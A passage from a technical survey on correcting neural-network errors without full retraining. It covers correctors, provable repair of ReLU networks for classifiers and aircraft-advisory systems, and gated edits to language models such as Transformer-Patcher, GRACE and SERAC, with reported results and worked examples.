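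In 2021, Gorban and colleagues extended the idea to a multi-corrector, a set of correctors with a dispatcher that sends each input to the most suitable one. In their full design, the dispatcher also revises the clusters as new errors arrive, and the affected corrector learns from those errors. Their experiments did not test this part because they used clusters fixed in advance.

They used the multi-corrector to predict errors in the CIFAR-10 network, and also to teach that network to recognise trucks, the class left out of its training. The data contained 5,000 pictures of trucks and 45,000 of other things. The dispatcher sorted the pictures of other things into clusters, and the corrector classed an image as a truck if the hyperplane for its nearest cluster separated it from that cluster. Performance stopped improving at about ten clusters. With 300 clusters and 100 principal components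 the system overfitted, although it still did about as well on new images as with ten clusters. With 300 clusters and 300 components performance collapsed, because each hyperplane had 300 weights to fit from only about 170 examples.

Building the ten-cluster corrector took 1.3 seconds on the same laptop that took more than ten hours to train the network. Gorban and colleagues do not propose it as a replacement for deeper retraining.

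### How a corrector compares with full training

Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2025), in *Error Correction in Multiclass Image Classification of Facial Emotion on Unbalanced Samples*, measured how much accuracy is lost by correcting a network instead of retraining it. Using 15,339 photographs of faces, each labelled with one of seven emotions, they trained a network on six emotions and then trained a corrector to recognise the seventh from the network's internal signals. They repeated this with each emotion left out in turn and compared the results with those of the same kind of network trained on all seven.

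Their corrector used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and can draw much more complicated boundaries than a hyperplane. It still performed worse than full training on every emotion.

| Missing emotion | Examples given to the corrector | Accuracy with the corrector | Accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 1,477 | 77% | 90% |
| Neutral | 791 | 59% | 90% |
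| Surprise | 426 | 51% | 78% |
| Disgust | 208 | 48% | 74% |
| Sadness | 616 | 24% | 78% |
| Fear | 101 | 24% | 43% |
| Anger | 216 | 20% | 67% |

The fully trained network saw about twice as many examples of each missing emotion as the corrector did, which may explain part of the gap. The number of examples doesn't explain all of it, because the corrector recognised 48% of disgusted faces after 208 examples but only 24% of sad faces after 616.

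The corrector also made some correct answers wrong. When it restored happiness, it changed 12.4% of the correct answers for sad faces to wrong ones, and it labelled 9.5% of all faces with other emotions as happy. In the test set, it correctly labelled roughly 1,160 more faces as happy and wrongly labelled about 220 others as happy. When it restored fear, it mislabelled only about 0.1% of other faces as afraid, but it missed three quarters of the frightened ones. Lebedev and colleagues conclude that building a corrector takes far fewer resources than retraining a network but is generally less effective.

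### Deleting, abstaining and relabelling

A corrector that detects a likely error can delete the output, refer the case to someone else or substitute a different answer. Deletion can remove correct outputs along with errors, and whether that trade is acceptable depends on what happens afterwards. Deleting a pedestrian detector's output has the same effect as reporting a clear road. Losing 5% of real faces at the airport matters much less, because the system can still estimate queueing times from the other 95%.

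Abstaining is safer when a person or another model takes over the rejected case. Tyukin and colleagues designed their 2024 corrector, whose guarantees do not depend on dimension, for this use. They tested it on a network trained to identify five types of vessel from photographs of broken Roman pottery. The training set had 13,994 photographs of one type and 639 of another. The network classified about 42% of the 887 test images correctly and assigned 569 of them, usually wrongly, to the type with the most training photographs.

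The corrector rejected 730 of the 887 answers. Of the 157 it accepted, 108 were right, so accuracy on accepted answers was 69%. It rejected about 90% of the network's wrong answers, but also about 70% of the right ones. An archaeologist would still have to identify more than four fifths of the pieces. That may be worthwhile if a wrong identification would spoil a catalogue, but the gain in accuracy comes from identifying far fewer pieces.

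The guarantees did not hold for every type in this test. For two types, the corrector should in theory have accepted at most 39% and 46% of wrong answers, but it accepted 7 out of 12 and 11 out of 15. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small numbers. Chance is a reasonable explanation for the 7 out of 12, but if the true rate were 46%, the corrector would accept 11 or more out of 15 only about 3% of the time. Another possible cause is that the researchers, who had few labelled photographs, used the same ones to choose the scoring rule and to set its threshold, which the theorem does not allow.

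Relabelling is harder than detecting errors, because the corrector also needs the right label. An automatic corrector has to guess it, but sometimes a person can provide it. In *Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices* (2025), users label the images that a device has misclassified. The method then updates the device's prototypes, which are stored vectors that represent the classes, without retraining the network.

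In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) restricted such guesses to errors they considered especially harmful, such as confusing benign and malignant tissue. One gradient-boosting classifier uses the network's class probabilities to predict whether its answer is wrong. Another predicts whether the network has confused the two main groups. If both predictions are positive, the system switches to the most probable class in the other group. The researchers tested this on skin lesions, prostate tissue and photographs of cats and dogs.

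| Error | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Benign skin lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant skin lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |
| Benign prostate tissue called malignant | 55 | 52 |
| Malignant prostate tissue called benign | 136 | 115 |
| Cat called a dog | 848 | 705 |
| Dog called a cat | 995 | 997 |

Errors of this kind fell by 34.1% for skin lesions, 12.6% for prostate tissue and 7.7% for pets. The corrected skin-lesion system was even slightly more accurate than a network trained only to tell benign from malignant (90.4% against 89.4%, a difference of about 15 images). But for skin lesions, the correction reduced only false alarms. The number of malignant lesions misclassified as benign rose from 67 to 70, and a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The prostate results are more reassuring, with 21 fewer missed cancers.

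The choice between abstaining and relabelling also affects which error detector is best. About a third of the skin-lesion answers that the trained detector flagged were correct, as were about half of those it flagged for prostate tissue. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates compared it with a simple rule that flags an answer when the network's highest class probability is below average. On skin lesions, more than half of that rule's flags were false alarms, but the reported scores imply that it caught about 72% of the errors, against 39% for the trained detector. When the system relabels, a false flag can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the researchers chose the trained detector, which is more selective. If a dermatologist reviewed the flagged cases, the simple rule might be preferable because it would miss fewer errors.

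Suppose there are two possible answers and a flagged answer is wrong with probability p. Keeping it leads to p mistakes on average, and switching it leads to 1 − p. If p is 0.67, switching is better than keeping, but referring the answer for a second opinion is better still if doing so is less than about a third as bad as making a mistake.

The case for referral is stronger when the two kinds of error do unequal harm. If one missed cancer is as bad as ten false alarms, the system should change "malignant" to "benign" only when the lesion is at least 91% likely to be benign, but should change "benign" to "malignant" once the chance of malignancy exceeds 9%. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates applied the same switching rule in both directions and list training that accounts for unequal harms as future work.

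## Can a repair be proved to stay within one region of inputs?

Tests on held-out images estimate how often a correction disturbs other inputs, but they can't rule out a bad answer on an untested input. For a network that advises pilots, even a rare bad answer may be unacceptable. ReLU networks divide the input space into regions with exact boundaries, which makes it possible to prove what a repair does to every input inside a region and every input outside it.

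### Linear regions

For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A linear region is the set of all inputs that share a pattern of on and off units. Each unit gives the region at most one flat side, so the region is a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon without dents. The formulas for neighbouring regions give the same output along their shared border, so the output is continuous there, although its slope can change.

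Fu and Li's two-input network, described earlier, computes y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). Its units switch on or off along the lines x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 2x₁, which cross at (0.2, 0.4) and cut the square of inputs between 0 and 1 into four linear regions. The output leaves its required range of 0 to 2 only in the region where both units are on. In that region y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1).

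### A patch for one region

Fu and Li's repair method, REASSURE, keeps the original network and adds the output of a second, smaller network to the original output. The second network combines a linear patch p(**x**), which corrects the faulty region, with a support network g(**x**), which switches the patch off elsewhere.

Linear programming, a standard way to minimise a quantity subject to linear inequalities, finds the patch. It brings every output in the region into the permitted range while keeping the largest change as small as possible. Checking the region's corners is enough, because a linear function on a polytope takes its highest and lowest values there. The faulty region in the example has four corners:

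| Corner | Original output | With patch −½x₁ − ½x₂ | With patch 0.25 − 1.25x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |

The solution Fu and Li print, −½x₁ − ½x₂, is wrong because it pushes the output at (0.2, 0.4) below zero. The patch 0.25 − 1.25x₁ satisfies the rule at all four corners. Its largest change is 1, which is the smallest possible because the output at (1, 1) has to fall from 3 to 2. The mistake affects only the illustration, since the linear program includes the condition that the printed patch violates.

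A region in high dimensions can have too many corners to list. For example, a cube in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a small image of a digit, has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. REASSURE therefore uses duality, a standard technique that replaces the conditions at the corners with a manageable number of extra unknowns and inequalities.

The support network works side by side around the region. For each side, let s be the margin by which an input satisfies that side's inequality, so that s is negative when the input is outside. Two ReLU units turn s into a ramp:

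r(s) = ReLU(γs + 1) − ReLU(γs).

The ramp equals 1 when s is zero or more, and it falls to 0 at s = −1/γ, so a larger γ makes it steeper. For a region with N sides,

g = ReLU(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N − N + 1).

This is 1 inside the region and 0 as soon as any single ramp reaches 0. The added network's output is then

h = ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K),

where K is at least as large as the patch ever gets in size. Inside the region g is 1 and h equals p. Where g is 0, both terms vanish and h is 0. In the narrow band between, h is p shrunk towards zero. The effect resembles multiplying p by g, which ReLU units cannot do exactly.

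With γ = 10 and K = 1, the output at (0.9, 0.9) falls from 2.6 to 1.725. The output at (0.2, 0.8), which the one-weight edit had changed, stays at 0.8. The point (0.95, 0) lies just outside the region, in the band where the patch fades, and its output drops from 1.9 to about 1.46, which still satisfies the rule.

### What the guarantees assume

REASSURE can always find a patch, because a linear patch can cancel the network's linear function in the region and replace it with any constant the rule permits. After the repair, the rule holds at every point in the region. The rule must be a set of linear inequalities on the outputs, such as "the score for 4 is at least as high as every other score". Fu and Li also prove that regions that do not touch the repaired one keep exactly the same outputs, provided γ is large enough. They give no formula for how large γ must be and leave that to future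 work.

For regions that touch the repaired region, the guarantee is weaker. Outputs in the band may change, but a neighbour that satisfied the rule before the repair still satisfies it afterwards. This guarantee covers only the rule that the patch enforces. For example, suppose the patch makes the network output "4" right up to the border, and the correct output in the next region is "9". Because the output cannot jump at the border, the network also outputs "4" in a sliver of the next region. A steeper ramp makes the sliver thinner but does not remove it.

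Inside the region, the patch can change answers that were already acceptable. At the corners (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), the original outputs of 2 and 1.5 were permitted, but the patch changes them to 1 and 1.125. If locality means keeping the old answer, these changes are side effects, and a large region may contain many of them.

REASSURE's repair is also minimal in the sense that no repair that stays linear on the region has a smaller maximum change to the output over all inputs, again for large enough γ. Other researchers minimise the change to the weights instead, with very different results.

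### The smallest change to the weights

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, looked for the smallest change to one layer that corrects a network's outputs on a given list of inputs. They held the inputs fixed and treated the weight changes as unknowns, which turned the search into a problem that existing network-verification programs can solve. Their test network read handwritten digits and had 100 watermarks, which are images that a vendor deliberately trains a network to label oddly so that the vendor can recognise stolen copies.

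Removing one watermark with a provably minimal change to the last layer cut average accuracy on ordinary digits from 97% to 87%. Removing five cut it to 59%, and removing all 100 cut it to 5%, which is worse than guessing. These runs minimised the largest change to any single weight, which spreads small changes over almost the whole layer. Minimising the sum of the changes instead gave a better average after one removal, 94%, but the worst case was 56%. In one run that minimised the sum, a change designed to remove five watermarks removed 80.

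Fu and Li removed the same 100 watermarks with REASSURE, and accuracy stayed at 96.8%. The task suits their method because each watermark is an isolated image, so the repair doesn't need to apply to any other input.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) made minimal weight changes much faster to compute. A weight in a ReLU network affects both the borders of the linear regions and the formula within each region. Changing it can therefore move an input from one region to another, which complicates the effect on the output. The method avoids this by running two copies of the network. The first determines which units are on, and the second computes the output with those on/off settings. If only the second copy is changed, the borders stay fixed, and the output at any given input varies linearly with the changes to one layer. Linear programming can then find the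 smallest change to that layer that makes the repair, or prove that none exists.

Because the borders do not move, the method can also repair a whole line or flat area of inputs by imposing the rule at the corners of each linear region that the area crosses. But the formulas on either side of a border can now change without having to match, so the repaired network's output can jump there, as Fu and Li point out. The method also does not limit the change to the repaired inputs.

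Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the side effects on SqueezeNet, an image classifier, restricted to nine classes. They repaired the network on 752 photographs chosen for being hard, of which it had classified 18.6% correctly. The repaired network classified all 752 correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points from 93.6%. Fine-tuning the original network until it classified the same 752 correctly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings. The 5.3-point figure is somewhat optimistic, because it comes from repairing the layer that gave the smallest drop on the same ordinary photographs.

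In another test they repaired a network on 100 lines of images, each running from a clean digit to the same digit in fog. The repaired network provably gives the right answer at every density of fog on those lines. On 10,000 other foggy digits, repairing the last layer raised accuracy from 19.5% to 65.5%, but accuracy on clean digits fell by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with the better of two settings reached 79.5% on the foggy digits and lowered accuracy on clean ones by only 3.2 points, but without a proof for the lines. With the other setting, accuracy on clean digits fell by 31.4 points.

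### Networks that advise aircraft

Provable repair suits control networks because they have few inputs and engineers can state rules for them. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, includes networks that take a few numbers about a nearby aircraft and recommend a turn. Verification programs have found inputs on which some of these networks break their safety rules.

Goldberger and colleagues tried to repair one of them in a loop. In each round, a verifier searched for a violation, and the program then made a minimal weight change to correct every violation found so far. They stopped the loop after several days, while the verifier was checking the third change. The violations found were far apart, so correcting one did little to correct the others.

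Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired another ACAS Xu network in 21 seconds. The network has five inputs, but the available software could compute the linear regions of a network this large only on two-dimensional areas. They therefore repaired the network on ten flat slices of the five-dimensional input space, and the proof covers only those slices. They tested the repair on inputs outside the slices, where it corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations and made none of 5,466 correct answers wrong, while fine-tuning made 650 wrong.

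Fu and Li used HCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu with three inputs, and repaired whole three-dimensional regions. The rule was that the network should advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The network broke this rule in 87 linear regions, and REASSURE repaired them all in about 2.5 seconds. To look for side effects, they checked 79 regions where the original network obeyed the mirror-image rule, and the repaired network still obeyed it in all of them.

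The two-copy method also repaired all 87 regions. Applying it to the first hidden layer broke none of the mirror-image regions in the full repair, though it had broken 8% of them in runs that repaired only 20 or 50 regions. Applying it to the last hidden layer broke 66%. Repairing the last layer had caused no harm in the ACAS Xu network, so the side effects of a minimal weight change evidently vary from case to case, and the proof does not bound them.

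### How far a repaired region reaches

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest repair in each of Fu and Li's comparisons. The HCAS figures after repair were measured on training data because there was no test set.

| Repair | Before | REASSURE | Two-copy method | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 digit images (MNIST) | 98.0 | 99.0 | 96.1 | 81.9 | 99.0 |
| 87 regions (HCAS) | 97.9 | 97.8 | 85.6 | – | – |
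| 50 photographs (ImageNet) | 83.1 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 82.1 |

The 100 repaired digit images came from the test set of 10,000, so they account for the whole rise in accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. Similarly, repairing 10, 20 and 50 images raised accuracy to 98.1%, 98.2% and 98.5%. Apart from what rounding might hide, the repair affected no other image. Retraining with 50 of the images, by contrast, raised accuracy to 98.7%, a net gain of about 20 images beyond those 50.

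This happens because the digit network has 512 hidden units, and two images share a linear region only if every unit is either on for both or off for both. Repairing a whole region, which Fu and Li describe as generalisation, covers infinitely many inputs, but they are tiny variations on one image. The HCAS network has only three inputs and 125 hidden units, so a region is a sizeable set of flight situations and repairing it is more useful.

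For the ImageNet photographs, Fu and Li attached the patch near the end of their version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. The patch took a feature vector as input instead of the pixels, which made it much smaller and meant it might also help with similar images. The patched network classified all 50 chosen photographs correctly, but its accuracy on other photographs fell by 1.8 percentage points.

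This loss does not contradict the theorem, which now concerns regions of feature vectors. Two photographs that look different can have feature vectors in the same region, and the patch then changes the network's output for both. This is more likely with hard photographs, which the network misclassifies because their feature vectors resemble those of another class. Proving that a repair stays within one region of feature space therefore does not identify which images it will affect.

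The same limit applies when these patches are used to delete personal data. In *PRUNE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reverse the aim of REASSURE by using a patch to make a classifier give a wrong answer on a training example whose owner has asked for its removal. They prove that a patch can do this for one example while leaving the answers on all other training examples unchanged. The patch sits after the layers that extract features, so an image with a nearly identical feature vector could also be misclassified. For large requests, they group the examples and patch a few representatives at a time.

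A wrong answer on the deleted example is easy for an outside auditor to check, but it is an odd sign of forgetting because, as Li and colleagues note, a network retrained without the example often still classifies it correctly. The patch also encodes the borders of a region around the deleted example's feature vector, so someone with access to the weights might learn something about what the owner wanted removed.

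### Growth and difficulty

Every REASSURE patch makes the network larger. In the HCAS experiment, the original network had roughly 3,000 parameters and each repaired region added 66 on average, so 87 patches add about 5,700. The two-copy method adds about 3,000 in total, regardless of the number of repairs, so REASSURE adds fewer parameters only up to about 45 regions. On AlexNet, each patch added about 500,000 parameters, so 50 patches would add about 25 million. Starting from the pixels would have taken about a thousand times as many parameters.

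REASSURE also needs a network whose output is piecewise linear. Convolutional networks with ReLU units qualify, since these units can reproduce the networks' other usual operations. Most language models use smooth activation functions and have no linear regions, so methods that add neurons to them need other ways to limit side effects. *WARP* (2026) offers proofs for repairs to inner layers of transformer text classifiers. It uses a form of optimisation that corrects the inputs to be repaired and keeps a safety margin on a list of inputs to preserve. It also certifies a small radius around each repaired input within which the answer cannot change. Inputs that are neither listed nor within such a radius have no comparable guarantee.

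Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, argue that provable methods often scale poorly to larger networks. Their method searches for better weights in the units that contribute most to an error. They give up proofs so that the method can be used more widely.

Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) examines how hard it is to decide whether changing at most k weights can make a network obey a rule on every input in a given region. The question combines "there exists" (a change) with "for all" (inputs). If the weights come from a finite grid, as they do in low-precision networks, the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP. With real-valued weights, it is in ∃∀ℝ, a class of problems about polynomial inequalities. The polynomials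 arise because unknown weights multiply one another as signals pass through several layers.

These results give an upper bound on the difficulty of repair. Wurm conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in both classes but has not proved it. REASSURE runs in polynomial time because it solves an easier problem. It adds new units instead of searching for a few weights to change, and it starts from a list of faulty regions. Compiling that list can be the slow part, since the number of regions can grow exponentially. Wurm also warns that searching over continuous weights and then rounding them changes the problem being solved. A proof made before the rounding may not hold for the installed network.

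### Regions chosen by people

A linear region is convenient for proofs, but its borders depend on how training happened to arrange the units. Some recent work instead proves results about a set of inputs that people chose for its meaning.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a person whom a network treats unfairly, meaning that changing only a protected attribute such as gender changes the decision. The set to repair contains every version of that person with other values of the attribute. Interval bound propagation computes, for each unit in the network, a range that is certain to contain every value the unit can take on this set. An optimisation program then adjusts the last layer so that everyone in the set gets the same decision.

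This guarantee covers generality within the chosen sets. For people outside those sets, the evidence is experimental. On average, the method removed 95.93% of the unfairness across four full datasets, compared with 71.44% for the best competing method. There is no such proof of locality. An earlier step retunes the feature layers by gradient descent, with only a small sample of training data to help preserve the network's other decisions.

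In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose a physical region for the repair. They start with a controller that has a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state that proves the controller safe. B is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one. At each step, its new value is at most λ times its old value, for some λ between 0 and 1. B therefore stays at or below zero, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. But when a new obstacle appears, the old certificate no longer proves safety.

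The repair draws a box around the obstacle and leaves both the controller and the certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it builds a new certificate from the layers of an existing one, using linear programming to choose new last-layer weights. It checks the conditions on a grid of states, with margins large enough to cover the states between grid points. If no suitable weights exist, it also adjusts the controller inside the box, and if that fails, it retrains both the controller and the certificate there. A final check covers moves into and out of the box, because the proof would fail if the certificate jumped from a safe value to an unsafe one at the edge.

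Lv and colleagues tested this on four small simulated systems, including a pendulum and a car on a hill, and added five obstacles to each. The repair succeeded every time. Retraining the whole controller and certificate succeeded only for the first obstacle in three of the systems and otherwise ran past its two-hour limit. In those three cases, repair was about 3.5 to 26 times faster than retraining, and the reported speed-up of 17.3 times is their average. Changing only the last layer's weights was never enough for the first obstacle but usually was for later ones, when the method could build on a certificate it had already repaired. After five obstacles, the controllers' average performance score was 16.2% lower than that of the original controllers.

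The size of the box greatly affected whether the repair worked and how long it took. For the pendulum's third obstacle, the repair took 14.5 seconds with the standard box. Shrinking the box to 0.6 times that size left too little room, and the repair failed. Enlarging it to 1.2 times meant adjusting the controller as well, which raised the total to about 160 seconds. At 1.4 times, the method had to retrain inside the box for more than 14 minutes.

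## How do added neurons and stored keys correct a language model?

Researchers often correct language models with gated edits because they don't have linear regions to rely on. A gated edit pairs each correction with a detector that turns it on only when the input resembles the one the model got wrong. The detector may be a neuron, a stored vector with a radius around it, or a separate classifier. Any of these can miss a rephrased question that needs the correction, or turn the correction on for an unrelated question, which is called a false activation.

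### One neuron for each mistake

Transformer-Patcher, the method of Huang and colleagues, adds neurons to a model's last feed-forward layer and keeps every original weight. If FF(**q**) is the layer's original output for the feature vector **q**, the patched layer computes

FF′(**q**) = FF(**q**) + a**v**, where a = Act(**q**·**k** + b).

Here **k** is the new neuron's key, **v** is its value, b sets its threshold and Act is the layer's activation function. Correcting a classifier takes one neuron for each wrong label. Correcting a text generator takes one for each wrong token (a word or part of a word), so a single wrong answer took up to five neurons in the experiments. The last layer is a convenient place to add neurons because no later layer can cancel what **v** adds.

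Gradient descent finds **k**, b and **v** by minimising

L = L_edit + L_on + 10 L_off.

- L_edit is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the corrected output becomes more probable.
- L_on = exp(−(**q**ₑ·**k** + b)), where **q**ₑ is the feature vector at the mistake. It is small when the neuron responds strongly to the mistake.
- L_off uses a memory of 40,000 feature vectors from other examples. One part averages exp(**q**ᵢ·**k** + b) over the 1,000 stored vectors that excite the neuron most. The other part does the same with the gap between each stored vector's response and the mistake's response, so that the mistake stays ahead.

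Huang and colleagues also subtract a constant in each part of L_off as a threshold. For the smooth activation function GELU, the constants are −3 and 3. Because the subtraction happens inside an exponential, it only multiplies the two parts by about 20 and 1/20. The loss therefore discourages responses to stored vectors without preventing them.

Huang and colleagues start the memory with vectors from the model's training data and update it as they edit. Someone who has the model but not its training data would need another sample of ordinary inputs. The sample doesn't have to be large, since shrinking the memory from 40,000 vectors to 5,000 made little difference.

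Huang and colleagues tested the method on a fact-checker with 110 million weights and a question-answering model with 139 million, both tiny by current standards. They ran each model through 20 short streams of examples and corrected every mistake as it appeared, about 63 per stream for the fact-checker and 139 for the other model. Nearly every correction worked, and at least 99% still worked at the end of the stream. The corrected models also gave the right answer for 82% of rephrasings, and both kept at least 99.6% of their test accuracy.

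A longer stream was harder. The original question-answering model would have made 2,766 mistakes on it, but the patched model needed 2,308 edits because some neurons also corrected later questions. At the end, 97% of the edits still worked. The model's test accuracy had been only 23.1%, and it kept 94.8% of that, a loss of about 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy on questions from its training data fell further, from 56.6% to about 51.6%. On the fact-checker's long stream, the original model would have made 1,231 mistakes. The patched model needed 998 edits and lost no measurable test accuracy.

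L_off was essential. When Huang and colleagues removed it and repeated the short streams, the question-answering model retained only 21% of its edits and 15.4% of its test accuracy. The share of rephrasings it answered correctly rose from 82% to 94%, but only because a neuron with no penalty for responding elsewhere fires on nearly every input, including rephrasings. With the penalty, the average neuron's response was 6.78 on its own mistake, 0.10 on random test questions and 0.00 on mistakes that earlier neurons had corrected.

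An edit to the question-answering model took 18.9 seconds on one graphics processor, and the long stream made the model 4.5% larger. Huang and colleagues recommend the neurons as a stopgap. The owner patches each mistake when it appears, fine-tunes the original model once enough have accumulated, and then removes the patches.

### Stored keys with a radius

A neuron responds to everything on the far side of its hyperplane. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the correction to a region around the mistake. GRACE attaches a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, which is the feature vector that entered the layer when the model made the mistake, a value that can replace the layer's output, and a radius. For a new input, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the input's feature vector is within that key's radius, GRACE substitutes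 the value; otherwise the layer runs as usual. To find a value that produces the right answer, GRACE runs one hundred steps of gradient descent. It needs only the mistake and its correction, not training data or rephrasings.

GRACE updates the codebook as mistakes arrive. If a mistake is far from all existing keys, GRACE adds an entry for it. If it is near a key with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius to cover it. If it is near a key with a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and sets both keys' radii to half the distance between them.

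These rules can undo earlier corrections. Suppose the feature vectors lie along a line and each new entry starts with a radius of 1. The first mistake is at position 0. The second, at 1.5, needs the same answer, so GRACE enlarges the first radius to 2 and adds no key. The third, at 2.4, needs a different answer, so GRACE adds a key there and sets both radii to 1.2. The second mistake is now outside the first key's radius but only 0.9 from the new key, so it gets the third mistake's answer. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) reports that GRACE loses edits when it shrinks overlapping regions.

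Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model, drawing on zsRE, a collection of factual questions with several wordings of each. GRACE needed only 137 keys because many questions shared an answer. The model's answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the right answers. Its score rose from 0.31 to 0.96 on the edited questions and fell from 0.72 to 0.69 on its original test questions. They also edited a classifier of US Supreme Court documents because the topic labels had changed over the decades. Its accuracy on the older documents fell from 99% to 81%, so an editor that leaves the weights unchanged can still do considerable damage when its keys apply to too many inputs.

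When each correction is a unique sentence, the codebook saves little space. Replacing 1,392 false sentences in generated biographies took 1,341 keys. Searching the codebook made a small model 1.32 times slower on average. This slowdown stayed the same as the number of keys grew to about 4,500, because the processor compares the input with all the keys at once. The owner can inspect the codebook and delete any entry.

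The starting radius controls how far each correction reaches. In a test with 3,000 edits, a radius of 3.0 produced better answers to unseen rephrasings than a radius of 0.1 and needed fewer keys, but it interfered more with other questions. The stream of edits in this test included other wordings of the same questions, which made it easier to generalize to unseen wordings.

In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) gave GRACE one wording of each question. On three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, at least 99% of the corrections worked for that wording and almost no unrelated answers changed, but GRACE corrected only 1% to 6% of rephrasings. On a fourth model, with 32 billion weights, fewer than half of the corrections worked even for the original wording. High locality was also fairly easy to achieve in these tests, because zsRE's unrelated questions resemble the edited ones in neither wording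 nor meaning, as Rizwan and colleagues point out.

Enlarging the radius does not solve the problem if the wrong inputs are closer than the right ones. Rizwan and colleagues found that feature vectors often reflect shared words more than shared meaning. For example, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" may lie closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". Any radius around the first prompt that includes its paraphrase then also includes the Portsmouth prompt. They therefore train a small network to map the feature vectors into a new space, where paraphrases are closer together and prompts that merely look alike are farther apart. Training this network requires examples of both kinds, a requirement GRACE was designed to avoid.

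Fang and colleagues changed GRACE to compare only the directions of feature vectors, because they noticed that a vector's length varies with incidental details of the prompt, while its direction depends more on the meaning. This raised generality from 7% to 33% on 1,000 edits, with no measurable loss of locality. Also moving each query towards the stored keys it most resembles raised generality to 93%. Their full method is one of several designed for much longer streams of edits.

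### A classifier in place of a radius

SERAC, described earlier, uses a trained classifier to decide whether a correction applies, where GRACE uses a radius. Its second model answers only if the classifier gives some stored correction at least a 0.5 probability of applying. That model reads the question together with the text of the correction, so it can also answer questions that follow from the correction but have a different answer. One correction in the tests changed a ship's type to "Gearing-class destroyer". If then asked whether the ship belonged to the Paulding class, the model should answer "false", but a stored value trained to produce "Gearing-class destroyer" would produce that phrase again.

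*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* compared SERAC with a simple cache that, like GRACE, returns a stored answer when a feature vector falls within a fixed distance of a stored one. The test applied ten corrections at a time and included questions whose answers followed from a correction and unrelated questions that looked similar. SERAC correctly answered 91.3% of the questions within a correction's scope and changed 2.8% of the answers it should have left alone. The cache correctly answered 51.5% of the questions within scope and changed 13.2% of the answers it should have left alone.

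Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier, which decides whether a correction applies. On the implied questions, the classifier recognised that a correction applied in 85.5% of cases, while the second model answered 98.7% correctly when given the relevant correction. In a fact-checking test, the standard classifier, which compares a separate summary vector for each text, changed 24.7% of unrelated verdicts. A slower classifier that reads both texts together reduced this to between 7% and 10%. Summary vectors may fail to capture small differences, such as between 105,000 and 111,000 deaths.

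SERAC needs a training set of corrections, each with examples of questions it should and should not affect. Hartvigsen and colleagues tried a variant that learned only from the mistakes in the stream. After 1,000 edits, it scored 0.31 on the edited zsRE questions, the same as the unedited model. Huang and colleagues trained SERAC's classifier properly but returned the stored answer directly instead of using a second model. On their long question-answering stream, this variant handled 90% of rephrasings, more than Transformer-Patcher's 81%, but kept only 69.4% of the model's test accuracy. It also needed 3,558 edits, nearly 800 more than the mistakes the original model would have made.

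SERAC doesn't use the internals of the model it corrects, so the same classifier and second model worked almost equally well with question-answering models of several sizes. Each correction takes about 3 kilobytes. However, the answer to every corrected question depends on the second model, which may be much smaller than the model being corrected.

### Why a distance test and a hyperplane test can coincide

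GRACE tests whether an input is close enough to a stored key, while Transformer-Patcher tests which side of a hyperplane the input is on. These tests generally select different inputs. For example, a vector that points in the same direction as the key but is ten times as long passes the hyperplane test but fails the distance test.

The difference disappears when every vector has length 1. For a key **k** and an input vector **z**,

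‖**z** − **k**‖² = ‖**z**‖² + ‖**k**‖² − 2⟨**z**, **k**⟩ = 2 − 2⟨**z**, **k**⟩.

So **z** is within distance r of **k** exactly when ⟨**z**, **k**⟩ is at least 1 − r²/2, which is a hyperplane test. Both tests accept the same round cap of the sphere. For example, a radius of 0.1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.995 and covers every direction within about 5.7° of the key.

Language models already do most of the necessary normalisation. Before a feed-forward layer reads a feature vector, a normalisation step typically puts the vector on a sphere and then rescales its coordinates by fixed amounts. An editor can reverse this rescaling. Sutton and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a neuron with ordinary weights can replace a GRACE key, without the separate search and the if-then rule that GRACE adds to the model's code.

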